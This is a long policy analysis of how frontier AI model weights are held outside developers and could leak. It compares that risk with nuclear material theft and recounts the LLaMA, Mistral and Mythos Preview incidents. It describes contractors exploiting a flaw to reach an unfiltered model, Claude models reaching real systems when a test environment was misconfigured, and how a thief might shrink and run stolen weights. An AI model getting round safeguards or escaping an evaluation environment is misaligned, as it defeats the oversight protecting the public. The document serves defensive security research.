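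Overseas data centres mostly belong to the same companies, but they involve a second government and a local workforce. Amazon has offered some Claude models from its data centres in Frankfurt and Tokyo, partly because customers want their data to stay in their own region. In May 2025 OpenAI and several partners, including the Emirati company G42, announced a one-gigawatt computing site in Abu Dhabi. There seems to be no public inventory of which sites hold which models' weights, and the announcements include little detail about who may enter the server rooms.

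Anthropic treats this spread as a problem. In August 2026 it published a 186-page report on the risks of its models, with an appendix on weight security. According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic expects weights to become harder to protect because new computing capacity keeps coming online at providers, some of which have less mature security than others. It doesn't name the less secure providers.

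### Government laboratories and customers' own machines

The clearest case of a developer handing over frontier weights is OpenAI's delivery of o3, then one of its strongest models, to Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists there and at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories. It delivered the o3 weights later that year, so Los Alamos can run its own copy without sending anything to OpenAI.

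Los Alamos is a secondary holder of OpenAI's o3 weights but may not be a weak link. It has guards, cleared staff and classified networks, and may well protect o3 better than OpenAI does. But in 2006, police on a drugs call found classified documents from the laboratory at a former contract worker's home, some on memory sticks. The public does not know how Los Alamos guards its copy of o3, whether OpenAI can audit it, or what happens to the file when the model is obsolete.

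Companies can also run closed models in their own buildings. In 2025 Google began offering its Gemini models on Google Distributed Cloud, hardware that a bank or ministry can install on its premises and run with or without an internet connection. The weights are on the customer's site, but Google uses "confidential computing", which keeps data encrypted while the chips process it, to prevent the customer from reading them. The French developer Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere also license closed models for customers to run on their own servers.

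An on-premises customer has unlimited time alone with the machine that holds the weights. Academic researchers have repeatedly defeated confidential-computing protections on hardware they could handle physically, so the encryption is a serious obstacle but probably not a permanent one. On-premises customers are the hardest group to assess because the customer lists and the security terms in their contracts are generally not public. They also vary far more than the handful of large cloud companies.

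### Outside evaluators and contractors

Developers also let outsiders test their models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) maps the security risks of this access, drawing on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. It lists evaluators including METR, which measures what tasks a model can carry out; Apollo Research, which looks for scheming; and Irregular, which tests hacking ability. Government bodies do similar work. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025.

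Hurel and colleagues distinguish three depths of access. With black-box access, an evaluator sends requests and sees only the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the scores it gives to possible next words. White-box access is full access to the weights, architecture, training data and development documents. Even an evaluator with white-box access need not become a secondary holder, since it could inspect the weights on the developer's machines without taking a copy. The seven kinds of risk that Hurel and colleagues list include model theft, accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that continues after the work ends. They describe these risks as poorly mapped and say that developers restrict access partly for that reason.

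Evaluators seem to rely mostly on hosted access. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had given the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to models, classifiers (filters that detect dangerous requests) and training data. Developers can provide all of this without handing over the weights, and there is no well-documented case of a developer giving an evaluator a copy of a closed frontier model to keep.

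An evaluator with hosted access may still have more capability available than an ordinary customer, because some tests require the developer to switch off safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for a test, got into real computer systems because a misconfiguration in a third party's evaluation environment let the models reach the internet. No one stole anything, but the incidents are direct evidence that evaluators' systems can be less secure than the developer assumes.

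The table includes contractors and selected customers, who have no weights but figure in the most recent incident.

| Kind of organisation | Current example | Weights or hosted access | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Amazon and Google with Claude; Microsoft with OpenAI's models | Weights, on the provider's machines | Number of copies; who holds the keys |
| Government laboratory | Los Alamos with o3 | Weights | How it guards and audits the copy |
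| Customer's own machines | Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud | Weights, encrypted against the customer | Most customers' names; contract terms |
| Overseas data centre | Amazon's Frankfurt and Tokyo sites with some Claude models | Weights, while the site serves the model | Which weights are where; who can reach the machines |
| Outside evaluator | METR, Apollo Research, the UK institute | Mostly hosted access, at varying depth | Exact terms; whether any evaluator has kept a copy |
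| Contractors and selected customers | Firms that rate Claude's answers; companies with early access | Hosted access | How well each firm vets its staff |

### LLaMA, March 2023

The first important leak was of LLaMA, a family of four language models that Meta announced as a research release on 24 February 2023. Meta offered the weights to academics, government bodies, civil society groups and industrial laboratories that applied and agreed to non-commercial terms. Seven days later, on 3 March, someone posted a link to the full set of weights, around 220 gigabytes, on the message board 4chan, making them available to anyone.

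Nobody has publicly identified the person responsible. The copy almost certainly came from someone Meta had approved, but that person may have been an honest researcher who shared it carelessly or an applicant who lied to get it. Meta said some people had tried to get around its approval process. Meta had thousands of applications to handle, and proof that an applicant is a real researcher is only weak evidence that he will keep a file to himself.

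Once the weights had leaked, Meta could not withdraw the models, correct them or see what anyone did with them. It sent copyright complaints to websites that hosted the weights or tools for downloading them, and some of the sites removed the material. But the files were also spreading through BitTorrent, where people who download a file pass pieces of it to each other, so there was no central server to shut down. A week after the leak, a programmer published software that could run the smallest model on an ordinary laptop.

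Two American senators wrote to Meta in June 2023 asking how it had weighed the risk of misuse. Meta still released the successor, Llama 2, in July as an open-weight model that almost anyone could download. The leak may have made this decision easier, but Meta already favoured openness and had commercial reasons for it, so the leak's effect is hard to judge.

Meta's researchers reported that the largest version of LLaMA, with 65 billion parameters, performed about as well as Google's much bigger PaLM. It was still behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released eleven days after the leak. Meta had never guarded LLaMA as a secret, so the leak is good evidence about what happens when a developer sends files to many recipients on trust, but weaker evidence about a cloud provider that holds a guarded copy under contract.

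### Mistral, January 2024

The second leak came from a customer. In late January 2024 an anonymous user put a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. People who tried it noticed that it behaved much like Mistral's closed models and scored close to GPT-4 on some tests. On 31 January Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model leaked by an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer.

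Mensch said that Mistral had built the model by further training Llama 2, and had finished the main training on 27 September 2023, the day it released its first public model. The file therefore leaked at most four months after that training ended. The time between delivery to the customer and the leak may have been much shorter, but Mistral hasn't published the delivery date.

Mistral had watermarked the leaked copy, a precaution that Meta apparently had not taken. A watermark is a hidden mark that can show where a copy came from, which may explain how Mensch could so quickly blame a customer's employee. It can help to find the leaker afterwards and perhaps discourage the next one, but it does not stop anyone from running the model. Mensch did not demand that Hugging Face take the file down, but left a comment on the page suggesting that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral.

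His relaxed response makes sense, because Mistral had already replaced the model and, he said, had distributed it fairly openly. The leaker seems to have wanted to share an interesting model rather than sell it. Nuclear screening programmes mostly look for debts or extremist views. An employee with the leaker's motive would be hard to spot that way, because he may not think he is doing any harm.

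### Mythos Preview, April 2026

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it judged the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release. It instead offered hosted access through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) lists eight of the recipients, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and reports about 40 others. The National Security Agency and CAISI reportedly had access too.

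People outside the programme were using the model on the day of the announcement. According to a Bloomberg report summarised by SiliconANGLE, they belonged to a private online forum, and one of them worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. The group combined this person's access with information from a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to train AI models. A source told Bloomberg that the group used the model regularly but not for hacking, reportedly to avoid detection. The group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

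Anthropic's August risk report probably describes the same incident, though some details differ. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) recounts that an outside tip in April led Anthropic to a few contractors at data-labelling firms, which pay people to rate and correct a model's answers. The contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work. The key worked for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that nobody had taken weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks.

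This was unauthorised use of a hosted model, so no organisation passed on the weights. Unlike Meta with LLaMA, Anthropic could end the access, which it did the same day, and look through its records of what the users had asked. But two weeks is a long time for anyone with a harmful purpose, and the discovery depended on a tip, much as the police found Smirnov's uranium while looking for stolen batteries.

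David Lindner, security chief of the software firm Contrast Security, thought a leak was bound to happen. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, that thousands of people probably had access across the chosen companies. Nevo's calculation about employees who can read the weights supports him. If 3,000 people have access and each has a 99.9 percent chance of keeping that access safe, the chance that all of them do is about 5 percent. The incident doesn't support Lindner's further inference that China already had the model, because the forum members had a contractor's help and nobody has produced evidence that a state did the same.

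The same platforms had a larger weakness: from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological filters did not run on any of the traffic from its human feedback contractors. The setting that turned off the filters also prevented any record of what they would have caught. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic conceded that someone who wanted to make a weapon could probably have been hired.

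Anthropic later had a model search the old transcripts. It flagged 1,197 as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from safety tests. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring, provided the search did not miss dangerous transcripts. Anthropic's oversight is less reassuring, because the company took eleven months to notice that 50,000 people had access to an unfiltered model.

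In July 2025 a member of the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025). As with Mythos Preview, the leak exposed a way to use the models, and there is no sign that anyone got the weights.

### Whether anyone has stolen frontier weights

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, a review by a large panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, stated that no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed by December 2025. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks are consistent with this if "theft" means that an intruder or spy took weights the developer was trying to keep secret. Meta and Mistral had sent out the files themselves, and recipients leaked them in breach of the terms.

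Nuclear analysts use the word "theft" more broadly, and apply it to Smirnov even though he was authorised to handle the uranium he took. By the same standard, an employee who publishes his company's licensed copy of a model has stolen it, and this happened at least twice before the end of 2025. The report's statement is best read as meaning that nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of closely guarded weights, not that weights have never leaked from a lawful holder.

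As of early December, no confirmed theft of frontier weights seems to have become public in 2026 either. The year's best-known cases involve hosted access or models that misbehaved in tests. In an older case, from 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and learned how its researchers design models, but is not known to have reached the weights.

The lack of public reports is only moderate evidence that nothing has happened. LLaMA and miqu became known because the leakers published them, and a thief who meant to use a model himself would not publish it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes notable cases that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and reports that only one, an attempt at distillation, involved its Mythos-class or Fable models. The report covers people who use Anthropic's service, so it cannot cover someone running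 a stolen copy on his own computers.

### How well the developers guard their own copies

A secondary holder is a weak link only if it is less secure than other holders, so the natural benchmark is the developer's own security. The most recent public evidence is a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Its main finding, as given in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), is that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale. SL3 is meant to stop criminal and terrorist groups but not capable states.

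Other accounts of the same report differ slightly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) also puts the companies "at or just below" SL3, while Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both below it. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied their security, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully" at that level. Whether they reach SL3 matters more for the threat from terrorists and criminals than for the threat from China. The question about states would be the same for a company just short of SL2 or SL4, but a company just short of SL3 may have a gap that a well-funded criminal group could use.

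Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair, because an outsider can't see whether a rule about approving access is enforced, and the true level could be higher or lower than the reviewers thought. But *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* comes close to RAND's conclusion. It says the company's protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, and not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no frontier developer currently meets that higher standard.

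The exclusion of sophisticated insiders may explain the words "just below". SL3 also covers insiders, so a company could meet the standard against outside criminals but not against a skilled employee. This is an inference, because neither the reviews nor the reasons for their ratings are public.

The August report lists ten controls on the weights. One requires two people to approve access, like the two-person rules at nuclear sites. Others require hardware security keys, allow only approved software to run, and restrict where in the cloud the weights may be stored. Another limits how fast data can leave the network, which is useful because weights are large. At a hypothetical limit of 10 megabytes a second, copying a two-terabyte file would take more than two days, and someone might notice in that time. The LLaMA files would have taken about six hours. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of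 the ten controls from the public version, so readers can't tell where the exceptions are.

Less is public about the other developers. AI Frontiers quotes Google's 2025 documentation for Gemini 2.5 as "aligned with RAND SL2", one step lower. That model is older, and Google may have improved its security since. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies in general at roughly SL3. All these figures come from company statements or outside judgements, not published inspections.

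No secondary holder appears to have a published rating on the RAND scale. The large cloud companies hold general security certificates, such as the American government's FedRAMP authorisation for cloud services. An auditor who grants one checks that the company has the required controls and follows them, but does not estimate whether a well-funded criminal group could copy a particular file. Los Alamos works under federal rules for classified information, which also don't translate into an SL number. An on-premises customer may have no outside assessment.

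Public evidence is therefore not enough to identify which secondary holders are weak links. Some, like Los Alamos, may be better protected than the developer, and the big cloud companies have long experience of defending other people's data. The most likely weak links are new data centres, and customers who run a closed model on their own servers without hardware that keeps the weights encrypted. Mistral's customer was in the second group, and nobody outside the two companies knows how well it guarded anything else.

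## How taking weights from a weaker holder differs from taking nuclear material

Stolen weights are harder to recover than stolen uranium because they can be copied. Police in Podolsk left Smirnov with no uranium when they took his bag, but confiscating the computer of the person who leaked Mistral's model would not have stopped strangers from running it. This makes a careless holder of weights more dangerous than a careless holder of uranium, though some of the other differences are less one-sided.

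### Copying and quantity

Stolen uranium is missing from the store, so a good count would reveal the loss, and the police can sometimes recover it. A thief can copy weights and leave the original in place and working. The copy is also easier to smuggle, since a model of one or two terabytes fits on a portable drive and border detectors would not pick it up. RAND sees no further value in securing particular copies once weights are public, so one holder's lapse can undo the security of every other holder of the same model. Luch lost 1.5 kilograms of uranium through its lapse, but the rest of the stock was no easier to steal afterwards.

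The difference in detection is smaller in practice than it sounds, because the owners of uranium also missed most of the known thefts. Stolen weights are clearly less likely to be recovered than stolen uranium.

Stolen weights are also a worse problem than stolen nuclear material because a single complete copy of a model is enough for any number of users. None of the better-supported nuclear thefts supplied even a tenth of a significant quantity, so a buyer would have needed about eleven thefts the size of the Prague one, and the sellers probably would not have known each other.

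A thief may need to take far less data than the whole file, though RAND doubts that 1 percent of the weights would be much use to anyone. Models still perform decently with only 4 bits per weight. Many models also consist of specialised parts called experts, and RAND thinks a quarter of such a model's weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. For a one-terabyte model stored at 16 bits per weight, a quarter of the weights at 4 bits each would take up about 62 gigabytes, or 6 percent of the original file.

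Stolen weights are also easier to sell than stolen uranium. Uranium buyers have to worry about fakes, but a thief with a model can let the buyer try it. He can also sell the same file repeatedly, while each gram of uranium can be sold only once. A thief who wants money has a reason to keep the file scarce, because publication would end his sales, so a theft for profit might reach only a few groups at first. But every buyer can resell the file too. The LLaMA and Mistral leakers gave their files away, so neither case is evidence of how weights would spread if people were paying for them.

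### What it costs to run a stolen model

A group with enough uranium still has to build a bomb, whereas a group with model weights needs computers to run them, and expensive ones for the largest models. Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Chinese developer Moonshot, is a reasonable stand-in for a stolen closed model because its hardware needs are public.

Three hosting companies have published figures. DigitalOcean prices the cheapest suitable single machine, with eight AMD chips, at about $38 an hour. Featherless calculates that a version compressed to 4 bits per weight needs two machines with eight Nvidia H200 chips each, and gives a median rent of $4.29 per chip per hour. According to Northflank, Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for production use but has published no minimum. The table converts these hourly prices to a month of continuous use.

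| Set-up | Per hour | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| Eight AMD MI350X chips, rented | $38 | $27,800 |
| Sixteen Nvidia H200 chips, rented | $69 | $50,000 |
| Sixteen Nvidia H200 chips, bought | n/a | About $740,000 once, plus power, cooling and staff |
| Sixty-four chips, rented at the H200 price | $275 | $200,000 |

These companies all have something to sell, so their figures are closer to sales quotes than to neutral measurements. The last row is for a service with many customers, which is more than a small group would need. At DigitalOcean's price, running the model costs about $900 a day. RAND's $10,000 budget for an SL2 attacker would cover about eleven days, and its $1 million budget for an SL3 attacker would cover about three years. The cost would therefore stop most amateurs from using a stolen model for long, but it would be unlikely to stop a crime syndicate.

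For ordinary work, running a private copy of a model costs more than using hosted access. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for hosted access, and DigitalOcean calculates that a user would have to produce about 1.8 billion tokens a month before renting a machine to run the model became cheaper. Someone using a stolen model below that volume would be paying extra to avoid the developer's monitoring.

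Besides money, a thief needs software to run the model. Moonshot had to write special software before outsiders could run Kimi K3 efficiently. A thief who takes only the weights of a closed model would have to steal the developer's software as well or find engineers who could write a substitute. RAND thinks those engineers might infer the model's design from the structure of the weights. Renting hardware would also put the stolen file on another company's machines, under an account that investigators may be able to trace.

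These obstacles are much smaller than those to building a nuclear weapon, which also makes a weak holder of weights more dangerous. How much more dangerous depends on the type of harm. In a cyberattack, the model may carry out most of the attack itself, while a biological weapon would still require a laboratory and people who could work in it.

### How stolen models age

Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so a thief can keep it in a garage while he looks for a buyer, as several did, without it becoming less useful. Stolen weights may be outdated before a buyer is found, because developers overtake their own models within months.

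Luisa Rodriguez put this point to Nevo in an interview she and Harris published. He agreed that it matters if the worry is which country has the best AI, although even then a theft might be worth years of progress. He thought it mattered little for misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has released a better one.

This seems right, but the danger of a stolen model can fall for other reasons. If someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model, the stolen copy adds nothing. Defenders may also fix the software flaws that the old model could find, though advice on making a pathogen does not go out of date in that way. No one seems to have measured how quickly any of this happens, so it would be rash to assume that a copy is harmless after a year.

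An old copy at a weak holder is therefore less dangerous than old uranium, but the holder may lose interest in it while it can still do harm. A superseded model on a customer's backup server resembles the leftover HEU at the Ulba plant, but would be easier to forget because it takes up no visible space.

### Tracing a leaked copy

The isotopes and impurities in uranium depend on how a plant produced it, so a laboratory can compare a seized sample with other seizures even if nobody prepared the uranium for this in advance. Such comparisons matched the uranium from Landshut to the uranium from Prague. Identifying the plant is harder because investigators need reference samples from it or good records. In the Prague case, they got only as far as "probably Obninsk".

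A copied file is identical to the original, so it contains no trace of where the copy was stored. The developer has to add an identifying mark before delivery. It can do this by making small changes to the weights, different for each recipient, that hardly affect the model's answers, and recording who received which version. If a version then appears online, the developer can look up who held it. Mistral's watermark apparently worked roughly like this.

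Such a mark helps only if the developer can examine the stolen file, which a criminal group using the model privately would not allow. Two holders could also compare their versions to see where they differ, and further training might blur the mark. Even a perfect match would show only which organisation the file came from, not whether an employee leaked it or an outsider stole it.

Hurel and colleagues' framework for access by outside evaluators lists another kind of mark, the output watermark, a hidden pattern in the text a model produces. It could show that a stolen model is in use even when nobody can find the file. But developers often add the pattern with separate software as the model generates text, and a thief who runs only the weights would leave that software out.

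Lieber and Press argued that governments would not give a bomb to terrorists because they would expect investigators to trace it. A company that receives a marked copy of a model's weights has a similar but weaker reason to be careful, since it could lose its contract if the copy leaked. If the developer hands out identical copies, a leaked copy doesn't show which holder it came from, so a weak holder of weights is more dangerous in this respect than a weak holder of uranium. Marking the copies reduces this difference, though mainly for leaks that become public.

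### Fewer copies, better guards and conditions of supply

The most reliable nuclear remedy was to remove the material, as the Americans did at Ulba. For weights, the equivalent is to give outsiders hosted access instead of a copy. Hurel and colleagues recommend giving evaluators a "no-export environment", where they can work with the weights but cannot take them out. They also recommend limiting access to what one evaluation needs and making login credentials expire automatically. RAND recommends that developers who want to reach SL3 keep weights in a few central places and require several people, including a senior executive, to approve each new copy.

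The removal of model weights is harder to verify than the removal of uranium. After the aircraft left Kazakhstan, an inspector could see that the store was empty. A holder that deletes a model has no easy way to prove that it kept no backup. Hurel and colleagues say that contracts should require data destruction, which gives the developer grounds to complain but no way to check. It is therefore much better to withhold a copy than to ask for it back.

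For most companies and evaluators, hosted access removes the chance of leaking a file, with little disruption to their work. A cloud provider still has to keep a copy to serve the customers, and someone can still misuse the model through another person's login, as happened with Mythos Preview. Hosted access also doesn't suit a customer like Los Alamos, which wants a model on a closed network.

Under Nunn-Lugar, the richer party also paid for better guarding. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda drawn from interviews and a workshop with more than 20 experts, proposes a similar arrangement between governments and AI developers. The most expensive security measures protect the public more than the company's profits, so a company left to itself will buy too few of them. A government could share the cost, offer tax relief or promise to buy from firms that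 reach a given security level. The agenda estimates that a developer could reach security level 3 (SL3) in about a year and SL4 in two to three, while SL5 would take at least five years and need government help. The paper discloses that three of its contributors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and audits and would gain from some of the recommendations.

Those estimates are for developers with large budgets. At SL3, RAND expects a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of all staff, whichever is larger. A cloud company already has that, but a hospital or small ministry that runs one model on its own servers probably never will, even if someone else pays for its physical security. Subsidies would do more good at a few large data centres, where each improvement would also protect later models. A customer with secrets of its own may also keep out a developer's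 inspectors, as Pakistan kept Americans away from its weapons sites while taking American money.

A supplier can also set minimum standards before it delivers anything. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, borrows this idea from the nuclear treaties. In his proposal, a new international agency would certify each country's rules for frontier AI, including its security rules, and only certified countries could import the most advanced chips. Within a country, a developer that refused oversight could not get enough chips for a frontier training run.

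Belfield's scheme works on developers because training needs a huge number of chips, which only a handful of companies can afford. It would do little against a thief, who needs only eight or sixteen chips. For secondary holders, it is more useful to attach conditions to the weights themselves. Hurel and colleagues would require a security assessment of every evaluator before it gets access, and a developer could write the same condition into a customer's contract.

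But the developer would need a standard to judge the customer's security by. Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for giving outsiders access to frontier models. Gekker and colleagues add that organisations and regulators lack practical ways to verify that anyone meets the standards that do exist, and that a weak audit can become box-ticking. They suggest as a model the American nuclear regulator, which stations at least two full-time inspectors at every working reactor site. That would be practical at a few large data centres, but hardly at every customer's office. A developer competing for customers may also be reluctant to turn one down for poor security, and once it has delivered an unsealed copy, it can only threaten to withhold the next one.

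### Staff checks, logs and sealed hardware

Staff screening can help protect weights as well as nuclear material, but it has the same weaknesses as in Pakistan. Ordinary commercial checks cover little more than criminal records and past jobs. Gekker and colleagues want governments to help AI companies look at debts, foreign contacts and signs that someone is open to blackmail, and to repeat the checks over time. RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases where employees were convicted of taking information out. That is a good reason to make reporting easy, but in most cases nobody had noticed anything, or nobody said so afterwards.

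Reducing the number of people to check helps more. RAND's benchmark for SL3 allows no more than 20 people to copy the weights. If each person is 98 percent safe, as Nevo assumes, the chance that none of the 20 leaks the model is about 67 percent, compared with 36 percent for 50 people. But the limit applies to a single organisation, and if five organisations hold copies and each trusts 20 people, the chance of no leak falls to about 13 percent. Screening would also have trouble with someone like the over-enthusiastic Mistral leaker.

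The two-person rule is a better fit. At SL3, RAND requires at least two people to approve any change to sensitive code, and warns that the rule fails if someone can open the files directly.

Material accounting has no direct equivalent for weights, because copying a file leaves the original in place. The holder can record access and transfers instead. RAND's measures start at SL2, with a log of every sensitive action, which users can add to but not edit, and regular searches of the network for unauthorised copies. SL4 adds one-way hardware connections, which stop an intruder who controls the main system from altering the log, and an alert for any communication that doesn't match a known, legitimate use. Hurel and colleagues also propose logging and reviewing evaluators' sessions.

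A log can show which account opened a file, while the books at Luch could never have shown who took material. But an inspector who counts uranium ten years late can still find a shortage, as at Sukhumi, whereas if nobody recorded a copy of the weights when it was made, no later inspection of the weights will reveal it. The logs also belong to the holder, so the developer sees them only if the contract gives it access.

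The closest equivalent to a material balance for weights is a limit on how much data can leave the machines that store them. RAND suggests a yearly cap for SL4 of perhaps 5 percent of the model's size, enforced by the hardware. A percentage makes more sense here than it did for the loss limit at Luch, since a thief needs a certain share of the model, but that share is hard to know. At 5 percent a year, a thief could take the 62 gigabytes in the earlier example in fifteen months. RAND therefore advises treating a model as if it were at most a tenth of its actual size, in which case the same theft would take more than twelve years.

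A cap that tight is hard to combine with normal business. A machine that produces 1.8 billion tokens a month, the point at which renting one for Kimi K3 pays off, sends out about 7 gigabytes of text. The model's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, so with RAND's safety margin the machine would use up its yearly allowance in about a month. Some of RAND's experts called the measure extremely useful, while others called it unworkable. Both views may be right, because a laboratory with a few hundred users could operate under such a cap but a cloud provider serving the public could not.

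Accounting for chips is another possibility. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe how a data centre could keep a register of what its chips have done, which inspectors would check by re-running some of the jobs. They designed this to catch secret training runs. The register would not show the theft of weights, because copying a file takes almost no chip time. It might show a stolen model running at a registered site, but Scher and Thiergart focus on sites with thousands of chips, and a thief could run the model on a single rack elsewhere.

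Hardware that keeps the weights sealed is the nearest equivalent to the coded locks on nuclear weapons. The weights arrive encrypted, and only a protected area inside the chip can decrypt them. The developer releases the key only after verifying that the chip is genuine and running approved software. Gekker and colleagues stress that a developer can then run a closed model on machines it doesn't own and still keep control of the weights. If the developer also issues keys that expire, it could make a delivered copy useless by refusing to renew them, which would restore some of the ability to recall weights that it loses with ordinary copies.

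The protection depends on how secure the chip is. When RAND reviewed it in 2024, the version for AI chips did not defend against physical attack, a gap that matters most for on-premises customers. Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips would withstand a well-resourced state. Most criminals are less capable than that, so it is probably already worth requiring any customer who insists on a local copy to use current hardware.

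Gekker and colleagues want to go further and build a "secure weight module" that would store the weights and do all the computing inside one tamper-resistant device with no general-purpose software. They cite estimates of 18 months to four years for making such a device resistant to state attackers, and think the complete module is probably several years from production. Its designers would also have to limit what the model's answers reveal, because someone who can ask it enough questions may still be able to copy some of its abilities by distillation.

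## Whether weaker holders would be the main route to terrorists and criminals

A criminal can get a capable model without stealing one, by downloading an open-weight model, buying a login from a reseller, or waiting for a company to publish a model it trained on a stronger model's answers. Whether weakly guarded copies would be the main route therefore depends both on what share of weight leaks would come from secondary holders rather than developers, and on what share of harmful AI use by terrorists and criminals would rely on leaked weights. Secondary holders could be the source of nearly all leaks even if almost no harmful use relied on leaked weights.

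### Adding up the chances of a leak

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described a flat island whose citizens each own a slice of land and build a sea wall on their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest wall, so making any other wall higher adds no protection. He called this the weakest-link case, to distinguish it from goods where everyone's contributions add up. A rich islander may gain more by paying for a poor neighbour's wall than by raising his own, and the same reasoning was behind Nunn-Lugar.

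Model weights resemble the island because one leaked copy is enough for any number of users. But water always comes in over the lowest wall, whereas a thief often doesn't know which holder is weakest, and an insider leaks from wherever he works. A more realistic model gives each holder its own yearly chance of a leak, *p*. If the holders are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* holders leaks in a year is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). The risk can be split between groups of holders by converting each chance into a rate, −ln(1 − *p*), and adding up the rates in each group. The table applies this method to invented numbers.

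| Developer's yearly chance | Secondary holders | Chance of at least one leak from them | Their share of the total hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 at 2% each | 33% | 98% |
| 1% | 20 at 1% each | 18% | 95% |
| 1% | 20 at 0.1% each | 2% | 67% |
| 10% | 3 at 2% each | 6% | 37% |

Most of the effect in the first row comes from the number of secondary holders, even though each is twice as likely to leak as the developer. Twenty holders that were each only as likely to leak as the developer would still account for 95 percent of the hazard, and twenty that were each a tenth as likely would account for two-thirds. Roughly, secondary holders are the larger source whenever their number times their average chance of leaking exceeds the developer's chance.

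Nobody knows the real chances, but the publicly known number of holders is closer to the last row than the first. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* lists two outside cloud services that offer the model, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock. Adding a government laboratory would make three, but the count rises quickly if each data centre is counted separately.

A developer may also leak more often than its security would lead one to expect, because it attracts more thieves. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer faces 50 serious attempts a year, each with a 0.2 percent chance of success, while a little-known customer faces four, each with a 0.5 percent chance. Each attempt on the customer is two and a half times as likely to succeed, but the customer's yearly chance of a leak is 2 percent, against 9.5 percent for the developer. A rating on RAND's scale therefore isn't enough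 to determine which holder is most likely to leak.

Independence is the model's most doubtful assumption, because holders share software. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand flaws in a single month. Linux runs most of the world's servers. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that attackers could now find long-tolerated flaws on a scale "that was once unimaginable". One such flaw could let attackers into many holders' systems in the same week.

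For a given risk per holder, a shared flaw makes it less likely that any holder leaks the model. If each of the twenty holders has an independent 2 percent chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak is about 33 percent. If all of that risk comes from one shared flaw, they leak together or not at all, and the chance is 2 percent. If half of each holder's risk comes from the shared flaw and half from its own mistakes, the chance is about 19 percent. Twenty simultaneous leaks of the same model are also hardly worse than one. In practice, however, a shared flaw usually adds to each holder's own risk instead of replacing part of it. It may also expose the developer, which probably runs much of the same software, and in that case the secondary holders would not be to blame.

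Shared staff also link organisations that are listed separately. A contractor who maintains servers for a developer and three of its customers could leak weights from any of them. The group that got into Mythos Preview relied partly on a contractor's access.

### Early American laxity and the Apollo plant

The United States was the first nuclear power, and for about 25 years it had weak security for some of its nuclear material. This counts against the assumption, made by people who worry about latecomers, that the first owner of a dangerous thing guards it best because it has the most money and experience. The Atomic Energy Commission issued its first security rules for private companies only in 1970, and Bunn calls them "quite weak". He describes official photographs of containers holding 48 kilograms of HEU sitting unguarded on an airport trolley before a flight. At another site, the main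 barrier around the HEU was a wall that a thief could have cut open with tin snips. The reprocessing plant at West Valley, New York, had enough separated plutonium for many bombs, with one guard during the day and none at night.

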